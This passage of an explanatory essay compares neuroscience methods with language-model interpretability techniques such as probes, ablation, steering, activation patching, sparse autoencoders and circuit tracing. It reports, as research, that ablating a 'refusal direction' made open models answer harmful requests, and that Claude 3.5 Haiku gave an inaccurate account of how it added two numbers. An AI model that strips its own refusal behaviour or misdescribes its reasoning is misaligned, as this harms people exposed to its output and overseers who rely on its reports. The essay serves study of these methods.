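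Studies that link differences between brains to differences between people have a more basic problem, which is that the links are weak. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues combined three datasets with about 50,000 people and correlated brain measurements with traits such as intelligence and mental health. The typical correlation was 0.01. Only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16. The number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* at *p* < 0.05, with an 80% chance of success, is approximately:

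*n* ≈ (2.8 / *r*)²

By this calculation, detecting a correlation of 0.16 requires about 300 people and detecting one of 0.06 requires about 2,200, without any correction for multiple tests. The typical imaging study had about 25. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so a study that finds a significant correlation when the true one is 0.06 will overstate it more than sixfold.

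Marek's numbers don't apply to most of the experiments in this section. Comparing the same person's brain during two tasks keeps differences between people out of the comparison, and the effects are often large enough to show up in one person. Tang needed only three participants because he had 16 hours of scans from each and tested each decoder on stories it hadn't been trained on.

### Can a scan decide between theories?

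Some psychologists doubt that they can learn much about the mind even from reliable imaging. In 2006 Max Coltheart reviewed cases in which researchers thought imaging had helped to decide between psychological theories, and found none of them convincing. He left open whether imaging might do so one day. Mike Page argued in the same journal that most theories of cognition specify which steps take place and in what order, but not where in the brain. No scan can refute a theory that makes no prediction about location. Coltheart later added that results that fit a theory support it only if some other plausible result would have counted against it.

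Henson (2006) replied that imaging can be useful without any prior knowledge of what an area does. Suppose that two memory tasks use the same processes according to one theory, but one of them needs an additional process according to another. If the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, this supports the second theory. Henson calls this forward inference, and it assumes that the same process uses the same areas in both tasks. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* points out that the test favours the second theory, because almost any difference can support it, while the first has to rely on finding no difference. Both theories may also be wrong.

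Kanwisher answers that an area's location matters less than what it does and does not respond to. In 1997 she and her colleagues described the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responded more to faces than to objects in 12 of the 15 people they tested. They found the area in each person with one set of scans, then measured its responses with another. This avoids several of the problems above, because researchers test one region instead of 100,000 voxels and don't need to blur the images to line up different brains. In a 2013 article with Mara Mather and John Cacioppo, Kanwisher argued that imaging can show whether the mind uses specialised or general-purpose machinery for a task, which is a question about cognition as well as anatomy.

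Evelina Fedorenko has applied the same approach to language. With Michael Behr and Kanwisher, she located each person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of meaningless words. In 2011 they reported that most of these areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, demanding memory tasks or music. In 2012 she, John Duncan and Kanwisher found that Broca's area contains regions that respond to language next to regions that respond to almost any difficult task. The borders between them vary from person to person, so averaging across people mixes them. That probably explains part of the weak result in Poldrack's analysis, since his cube may have contained some of each. In 2017 Evan Gordon and colleagues published brain maps of ten people, each scanned for more than ten hours, which showed individual details that group averages had hidden.

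The separation of language from other thinking is relevant to an old theory that people reason in the words of their own language. In 2009 Martin Monti and colleagues scanned people as they judged whether one statement followed from another. Purely logical arguments, with terms such as "if" and "or", mainly engaged areas outside the language areas. If people reasoned in silent sentences, the language areas should have been active. Coltheart asked for this kind of evidence, because a different result was plausible and would have favoured the theory.

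Studies of brain-damaged patients had already pointed to the same conclusion. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 that three men who had lost most of their grammar could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. This evidence is in some ways stronger than the scans, because an area that looks inactive in a scan may still contribute through a small number of neurons, whereas these patients managed without much of their language system. But there were only three of them, their injuries were large and irregular, and their brains might have reorganised afterwards. Scans of healthy people make that explanation less likely. The scans reveal much less about how people solve a logical problem, for the same reason that they can't settle how people search a memorised list of digits in Sternberg's task.

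## What can be recorded and changed in a language model but not in a human brain?

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah gave six reasons why he thought studying artificial networks was easier than studying brains, though he admitted that he knew little about neuroscience. Researchers can record how every unit in an artificial network responds to as many inputs as they like. They know every connection and its strength. Many units in image networks are copies of each other, which leaves fewer to study. Researchers can also design an input to excite a chosen unit, disable or edit any part of the network, and give colleagues an exact copy of it. Two years earlier, the neuroscientists Storrs and Kriegeskorte had written that artificial networks "permit perfect access to the entire system".

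The table below assumes that researchers have the model's weights, which they often don't. Laboratory animals have their own column because neuroscientists can do far more with them than with people.

| | Language model | Living human brain | Laboratory animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units recorded | All | Hundreds of neurons at a time, or averages over many more | Nearly all in some worms and fish, up to a million neurons in mice |
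| Noise | Tiny rounding differences | Large | Large |
| Timing | Every step, in order | Milliseconds with electrodes, EEG and MEG, seconds with fMRI | Milliseconds with electrodes |
| Connections and strengths | All, exactly | Unknown, except in small samples of removed tissue | Complete maps for the worm and the fly, with strengths estimated |
| Number of trials | As many as the budget allows | Minutes to tens of hours per person | Often many sessions per animal |
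| Exact repetition | Yes | No | No |
| Resetting | Yes | No | No |
| Copying | Yes | No | No |
| Gradients | For every activation and weight | None | Only estimates, from a network trained on recordings |
| Changing a chosen unit | Any unit, to any value | Patches of tissue | Chosen neurons, in small groups |
| Training history | Saved stages and data, if the developer releases them | Memories and records | Controlled upbringing, repeated recordings |

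### A complete recording of a thousand tokens

Llama 3.1 70B, the model that Centaur's developers started from, has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. A recording of the whole residual stream for 1,000 tokens, with two bytes for each number, takes up:

80 × 8,192 = 655,360 values per token

655,360 × 1,000 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 gigabytes

That fits easily on a phone. The feed-forward parts contain another 2.3 million units per token, but researchers don't need to store any of these numbers permanently because they can recompute them from the weights and the text.

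A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words, or five minutes of an audiobook. In five minutes, a scanner that measures 100,000 voxels every 1.5 seconds records 20 million values. The model yields only about 33 times as many for the same text. The more important difference is that the model's next layer takes exactly the recorded numbers as input, whereas a voxel's value is an average over hundreds of thousands of cells and several seconds, which no neuron receives. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons fired in each millisecond of those five minutes would take about 3.2 million gigabytes, and would still leave out everything that happens inside a neuron between spikes.

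### Electrodes in patients

Of all brain recordings, those from electrodes inside the brain are the most similar to the recordings that interpretability researchers make of language models. For *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) inserted a probe with 384 recording channels into a part of the temporal lobe that processes speech. Their eight patients were awake during brain surgery and listened to sentences for 8.3 minutes. The team recorded 685 neurons at nine sites, with between 37 and 117 at each. The 117 neurons at the best site are about one in 700 million of the brain's neurons. Some of the recorded neurons fired mainly at nasal sounds such as "m" and "n", and others only when a sentence began. The team also predicted each neuron's firing from 44 features of the speech, but the predictions had an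 average correlation of only 0.18 with the actual firing.

Recording more human neurons requires more patients. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* covers 3,173 neurons, which required combining recordings from 25 newly recruited patients with an older dataset from 40. In *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, eight probes recorded up to 3,000 neurons at once in a single mouse. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites a report of up to a million mouse neurons imaged at once, and nearly complete recordings of the nervous systems of a tiny worm and the zebrafish.

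*Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans* studied ten patients, all with epilepsy. Doctors had placed the electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures, so the researchers had little say in which brain areas they studied.

Larger electrodes on or in the brain record from more of it. *The "Podcast" ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* contains recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people who listened to a 30-minute story. But an electrode on the brain's surface combines the activity of thousands of neurons, which can hide information. In *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus*, arrays of fine electrodes in three epilepsy patients picked up information about the sounds and meanings of words, although the nearest surface electrodes showed no detectable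 change in signal strength.

Access to human neurons is improving. *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow* (Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings made in Britain with the kind of probe that Leonard's team used. Earlier reports had come from only a few American centres. The British team recorded from six patients during a routine operation to drain fluid from the brain. Recording added 30 minutes to the surgery and caused no complications, and the yield rose to 146 neurons as the team solved technical problems.

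Implants that stay in place allow much longer studies. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a paralysed man who used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that its first long-term patient, who received an implant in June, could use it to hold a conversation. The company also said it could distinguish the neural patterns of attempted and imagined speech. That would be useful for studying thought, but the claim is based on one patient and comes from a company with a product to promote. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reports that studies of such implants are small, sometimes describe the same patients, and often lack long-term follow-up. Nobody can yet call any type of implant generally safe, so researchers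 can't offer one to healthy volunteers just for research.

### Measuring and disturbing the brain from outside

EEG and MEG can track brain activity in healthy people millisecond by millisecond. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard used EEG to record people reading sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". About 400 milliseconds after an odd word like "socks" appeared, the voltage on the scalp was clearly different from the voltage after a word that fitted.

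Both methods are weak at locating brain activity. The skull blurs the electrical signal, and a sensor outside the head detects only the combined effect of many thousands of neurons that are active together. Different arrangements of active neurons can also produce the same pattern at the sensors. More sensors reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, so researchers have to make assumptions about where the activity is likely to be.

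Researchers can test whether a brain area contributes to a task by disturbing it with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which causes an electric current in the cortex below. In 1991 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and colleagues used rapid pulses to stop patients from speaking while they counted aloud. The effect wears off, so researchers can use TMS to test the role of an area in healthy people instead of relying on patients with stroke damage. But the pulse affects a patch of cortex at least a centimetre wide, containing millions of neurons with different functions, and it can't reach deep areas without also affecting the tissue above them.

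Surgeons can stimulate smaller areas with electrodes. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through the face-selective areas of a patient who was waiting for epilepsy surgery. The patient said that Parvizi's face had turned into somebody else's, while other objects in the room looked much the same. This is better evidence that these areas contribute to seeing faces than any scan provides. However, the experimenters could only distort the face, not choose whose face the patient would see instead.

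Optogenetics allows finer control in animals. In 2020 Henry Dalgleish, Michael Häusser and colleagues trained mice to respond when a laser activated neurons in the brain area that processes touch from their whiskers. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 chosen neurons. But researchers must first genetically alter the neurons. Mineault and colleagues also note that few laboratories have adopted methods that control neurons in precise patterns.

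In a language model, researchers can set any activation to any value, for one token or all of them, and then restore the original value. Researchers replaced "France" with "Japan" this way in Gemma-3-4B. To do the same in a person, a neuroscientist would have to find the neurons that represent France and have a way to control each one separately.

### Maps of the brain's wiring

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. In 1979 Francis Crick gave an example of an impossible request that neuroscientists shouldn't bother to make: the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse as it watched videos. Then they removed the tissue, cut it into nearly 28,000 slices and spent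 six months photographing them with electron microscopes. The images take up two million gigabytes and show more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. By comparison, the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes.

The mouse map still does not fully meet Crick's request. The researchers recorded only excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and they recorded them over 14 sessions rather than all at once. They have checked only some of the computer's reconstructions by hand. They could map the wiring only after the animal's death, so they can't test new ideas on the same neurons.

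A fruit fly's brain is small enough to map completely. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, mapped 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, a volume of less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Imaging took 13 months, and correcting the computer's mistakes took an estimated 44 years of human work. Even so, the team could trace both ends of only 40.1% of the detected connections to neurons they had checked.

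A finished map also lacks information that comes with every artificial network. Olah pointed out that a connectome doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. According to *Connectomes*, a recent review, researchers infer excitation or inhibition from the chemical the neuron probably releases, and estimate strength from the number of synapses. Errors in either carry over into any simulation of the brain. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, the same wiring diagram is often compatible with several patterns of activity, but recordings from a few of the neurons can help determine which is right.

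### Repetition, gradients and training history

Neurons respond a little differently each time, so experimenters repeat a stimulus and average the responses. Leonard's team played ten of its sentences ten times each. But hearing a sentence changes the brain, so the tenth playing does not start from the same state as the first. Later researchers could not study these neurons either, because surgeons removed the tissue around the probe as part of the treatment. Researchers can run a language model from the same state on as many copies as their computers can handle, and other laboratories can examine the same units. Olah and his collaborators referred to one unit of an image network by its number, 4c:447, and called it the car detector.

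Repeating a language model's computation exactly takes some care. Computers round off numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the number of requests a machine is handling. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times, with the program always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. After they fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. They could remove this variation, which came from the software, but nobody can remove the noise in a brain.

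Researchers can also calculate gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change in one of the network's numbers would affect the output:

change in output ≈ gradient × small change in activation

A single calculation running backwards through the network gives the gradients for all 655 million values in the example above. It takes about twice as much computation as running the text forwards. The equivalent experiment on a brain would be to nudge each neuron separately and measure the effect on what the person says.

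Gradients also let researchers design inputs. Suppose that a unit in an image network responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect the whole head, or just an ear or some fur. To find out, researchers can start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to excite the unit more. Neuroscientists have borrowed the technique by training an artificial network to predict the activity of an animal's neurons and then using that network's gradients. Olah doubted that this is equally informative, because the image might include details that excite the artificial neurons but make no difference to the real ones. The technique is also harder to use with language models, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can.

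Another advantage Olah listed, the small number of units to study, also applies less well to language models. He estimated that early vision in one image network involves about 1,000 distinct units, compared with 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex, so a small team could study every unit. A language model uses the same weights for each token, but nobody can examine 2.3 million feed-forward units one by one.

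Researchers can save copies of a language model throughout its training and examine them later, which they can't do with the brain of a person learning grammar. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a family of 16 language models, with 154 saved stages of training for each and the exact order of the training text. They also went back to earlier stages of some models and repeated the rest of the training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, which reduced gender bias on their tests. A comparable experiment on a child would be impossible because researchers can't return the child to an earlier stage of development, and it would also raise ethical objections.

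### Who can look inside the models

Most researchers don't have this access to the most capable models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, and outsiders can usually only send text and read the reply, much as a psychologist without a scanner can only study behavior. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had to attack OpenAI's service to find out the width of some of its models. Anthropic could look for signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that it suspected a test, but outside researchers can't check that result unless the company lets them.

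Researchers without such an arrangement work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are some months behind the leading companies' models. This gap hardly matters for studying how a model recalls the capital of France, which much older models can also do, but it matters more for studying abilities or safety problems that appear first in the newest models. Most developers of open-weight models also don't publish their training data or many saved versions from during training, so experiments on learning mostly use smaller models such as Pythia.

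Large experiments are expensive as well. The 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 70B don't fit in the memory of one 80-gigabyte chip, so researchers need at least two to run the model in its original form. When Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, a set of tools for finding features in its open Gemma 2 models, it stored more than 20 million gigabytes of activations, ten times as much data as the images of the mouse cortex. Universities can share some of the cost. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open models on its own computers and lets researchers elsewhere record and change their activations over the internet.

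## How are activations analysed, and which brain methods do the techniques resemble?

Even a complete recording of a language model's activations is only a set of numbers without labels. Researchers use several techniques to find out what the numbers represent and what they do. Most of these techniques resemble methods from brain research, and some came directly from that field.

| Technique | What researchers do | Closest brain method | What a positive result supports |
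|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on activations | Multivoxel decoding | The activations contain the information |
| Representational similarity analysis | Compare which inputs get similar responses | The same method | Two systems group inputs in similar ways |
| Ablation | Remove a unit or direction | Lesions | The model needs what they removed |
| Steering | Add a direction | Electrical stimulation, optogenetics | The direction can change the output |
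| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run into another | None in people | The copied activations carry what differs between the inputs |
| Sparse autoencoder | Split activations into many features, few of them active at once | Sparse coding models of vision | The activations contain recurring patterns that people can name |
| Circuit tracing | Estimate how features influence each other | Wiring diagrams, loosely | A hypothesis about the steps of a computation |

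### Probes and similarity

A linear probe is the kind of classifier that neuroscientists train on voxels, applied to activations. For the activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ at one layer and token position, it computes:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

For example, to find out whether Gemma-3-4B represents which countries are in Europe, researchers could record the 2,560 numbers at each country's name in many sentences. They could then fit the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* on half of the countries, leaving the model unchanged, and test the probe on the other half.

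If the probe succeeds, the layer probably contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. But a probe can also succeed because it learned the answers during its own training. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested training the same probe on random labels, such as a made-up category for each word. If it does almost as well on those, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Ma and Rui's study of rhyme showed that even a valid result doesn't establish whether the model uses the information.

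*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, dates the boom in probing to 2016–2019. It cites probing's success across many models as evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions. It also notes exceptions, such as the finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

A probe examines one system at a time. Comparing a brain with a model is harder, because nobody knows which voxel should correspond to which unit. Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by comparing relations between responses. Researchers give both systems the same inputs and calculate, for each pair of inputs:

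dissimilarity = 1 − correlation between the two response patterns

They then correlate one system's dissimilarities with the other's. Here are some invented values for three words:

| Pair | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cat, hammer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| dog, hammer | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.96. Three pairs are far too few to support a conclusion, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs, to compare fMRI scans of people with recordings of single neurons in monkeys. In both species, the visual cortex separated animate from inanimate things.

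A high correlation means that the two systems treat the same inputs as similar, though their computations may differ. Some researchers have used similarity measures to argue that separately trained networks converge on the same representations. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found these results fragile, and they think the evidence better supports the weaker claim that networks often develop similar procedures.

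### Lesions and stimulation in a network

Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. The simplest version sets a unit's activation to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero in normal use. Zeroing them can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, so the output may get worse even if the unit had nothing to do with the task. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts disrupts the network less, but can cause the same problem.

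Researchers can also ablate a direction instead of a unit. They often find the direction by subtracting averages:

*v* = mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it

After scaling *v* to length 1, they can remove it from a list of activations *h* or add more of it:

ablation: new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

steering: new *h* = *h* + α*v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and α sets how much of *v* steering adds. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4), while steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4).

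In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models. They found a direction in each model by subtracting its average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because general damage to a model could explain the lost refusals but not why adding the direction causes new ones.

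Steering resembles electrical stimulation of the brain, except that it lets researchers choose the concept, which Josef Parvizi's team could not do when stimulating a patient's face areas. Both interventions may produce activity that would never occur naturally, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the system normally uses the direction.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching avoids some of this artificiality because the inserted activations come from the model itself. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

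1. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save the activations.
2. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in".
3. The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activations of one component copied from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activations carry information that distinguishes the two prompts. To measure partial effects, researchers take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and calculate:

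normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the difference in scores is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. If patching an attention head raises it to −3, the effect is:

(−3 − (−6)) / (6 − (−6)) = 3 / 12 = 0.25

If patching another head raises it to 3, the effect is 9/12, or 0.75. Using the probability of "Paris" instead would give a different impression. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the results would be:

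| Run | Score difference | Normalised effect | Probability of "Paris" | Effect measured by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −6 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| First head patched | −3 | 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.05 |
| Second head patched | 3 | 0.75 | 95.3% | 0.95 |
| Clean | 6 | 1 | 99.8% | 1 |

The second head matters three times as much as the first when measured by score, but seems to matter about twenty times as much when measured by probability. This is because probability changes steeply when the two answers are close in score and hardly at all otherwise. Zhang and Nanda recommend the score difference, partly because probability can also miss components that work against the right answer.

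*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. If two heads both carry the location of the Eiffel Tower and either is enough, copying one clean head into the corrupted run restores "Paris". Corrupting one head in the clean run has no effect, because the other still supplies the location. Lesion studies can similarly miss a brain area's contribution when another area can compensate.

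The choice of corrupted prompt can change the conclusion. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject of their prompts, such as the name of a landmark, and traced factual recall in the model GPT-2 XL mainly to feed-forward parts in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared, whereas with noise it was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, though they do not call the original result an illusion.

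To patch a person's brain, a neuroscientist would have to record activity in part of it while the person read about the Eiffel Tower, then recreate exactly that activity in the same part while they read about the Colosseum. The closest experiments use optogenetics in mice. In 2019 James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues found one group of neurons that responded to vertical stripes and another that responded to horizontal stripes. When they reactivated one group with light, the mice behaved as if they had seen the corresponding stripes, even in darkness. But the team controlled only a small number of neurons.

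Patching components one at a time requires a separate run for each, which is too slow for millions of units. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient

This method treats the network as if its output changed at a constant rate between the two inputs. Hanna and colleagues found this method often inaccurate and used a version that calculates the gradient at several points between the inputs.

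### A search for language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied Evelina Fedorenko's functional localiser, a test for language areas in the brain, to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units, so 1% is about 1,300.

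Then they ablated the selected units in ten models. Mistral-7B now continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they ablated the same number of random units instead. Ablating only 0.125% of a model's units lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.1 for random units. Similar localisers for demanding reasoning and theory of mind gave mixed results, with signs of specialised units in only three and four of the ten models, respectively.

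Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation for the language result. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing these values imprecisely can ruin the model's output. A test for large differences tends to select such units, and setting them to zero would harm almost any ability. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a small random sample would probably miss most of them. Another problem is that AlKhamissi and colleagues counted each number in the residual stream as a unit, though nothing in a transformer's design gives individual numbers there their own meaning.

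The size of the lesion also matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units ablated, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the effect did not depend on which units were chosen.

A larger study from 2026 avoids several of these problems. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of feed-forward units for each of 46 tasks, in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Instead of setting the units to zero, they gave them the activations from an altered version of the same problem, for example with "keys" in place of "key". They then tested the model on the other 45 tasks:

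| Units disrupted | Fall in accuracy on similar tasks | Fall on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that large models use partly separate units for these kinds of task, but it doesn't show that a model can reason without language. Swapping in activations from "keys" removes one grammatical distinction, and a model that confuses singular and plural can still read an arithmetic problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model that had lost its language units could no longer do any task presented in words, but Rosemary Varley's patients could still do arithmetic because they could read it as symbols.

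Hanna and colleagues found a less clear division when they compared circuits for ten tasks in five smaller models. Pairs of circuits for grammar or word meaning typically shared 15% of their combined connections, hardly more than the 11% shared when one of the pair was for reasoning or factual knowledge instead. However, circuits for grammar and word meaning performed each other's tasks better than they performed the other tasks. Han and colleagues may have found a clearer division because they used larger models, or because they compared units instead of connections.

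*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for a double dissociation between languages in 17 models. Ablating units selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but ablating English-selective units hurt English more in only five. The method used to measure a unit's importance affected which language the study could localise and how cleanly.

### Why single units respond to unrelated things

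A unit in a language model often responds to several things that have no obvious connection. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to share. Suppose a network with only two units has to represent three features. It can give each one a direction of its own:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
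| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit stands for a single feature, but the network can still tell the features apart. For each feature, it multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. For a French text, this gives 1 for French and −0.5 each for law and baseball. For a French legal text, the two units' activations are 0.5 and 0.87, which gives about 0.5 each for French and law and −1 for baseball. But if all three features occur together, their contributions to the activations cancel out and the information is lost.

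Superposition therefore works best when only a few features are present at a time, and it works much better with more units. The directions in the example overlap by 0.5, ignoring the sign, but two random directions in Gemma-3-4B's residual stream, which has 2,560 numbers, typically overlap by only about 0.02. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since units can come to respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own.

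A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. One half turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero. The other half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, a reconstruction of the original list. Training minimises:

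loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the feature strengths that keeps most of them at zero. If λ is 0.1, using a feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making all the strengths smaller and the directions longer, without making the features any sparser.

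Sparse coding comes from research on the brain. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that would let them rebuild photographs of nature by combining only a few at a time. The patterns they found resembled the edges and bars that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. They applied sparse coding to images to explain what neurons represent, while interpretability researchers apply it directly to a network's activations. Mineault and colleagues would like neuroscience to adopt methods from interpretability in turn.

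To interpret a feature, researchers or another language model read the passages where it is most active and label it. The label is a guess that they can test by steering. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

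### Tracing a computation from feature to feature

Features show what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from one representation to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, a method from Anthropic, estimates those steps with a replacement model. Researchers train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For a particular prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns and add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The influence of one feature on another is then simple to calculate:

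influence of A on B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active in a model and how strongly each affected the others. Researchers remove the weak connections, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting hypothesis by changing the features in the original model. The graph only loosely resembles a connectome, because it applies to a single prompt, while a connectome shows all of a brain's connections whatever the brain is doing.

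*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as working out the state.

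When the researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital barely changed. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features mostly unchanged, and the model gave an answer that was not a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Keller and Eisenmann count such circuits as evidence of multi-step symbolic reasoning, in a network that nobody designed to manipulate symbols.

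The other case was the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at once, unlike the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

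The feature for the last digit was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting point of 1959. It used the same feature to arrive at 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

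When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate them by a separate process. The model's answer resembles the plausible but mistaken reasons that shoppers in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's study gave for their choice of stockings. But Lindsey and colleagues had told the model to answer in one word, so it had no written steps to report. The result doesn't show that a model which works through a sum in writing would also misdescribe its method.

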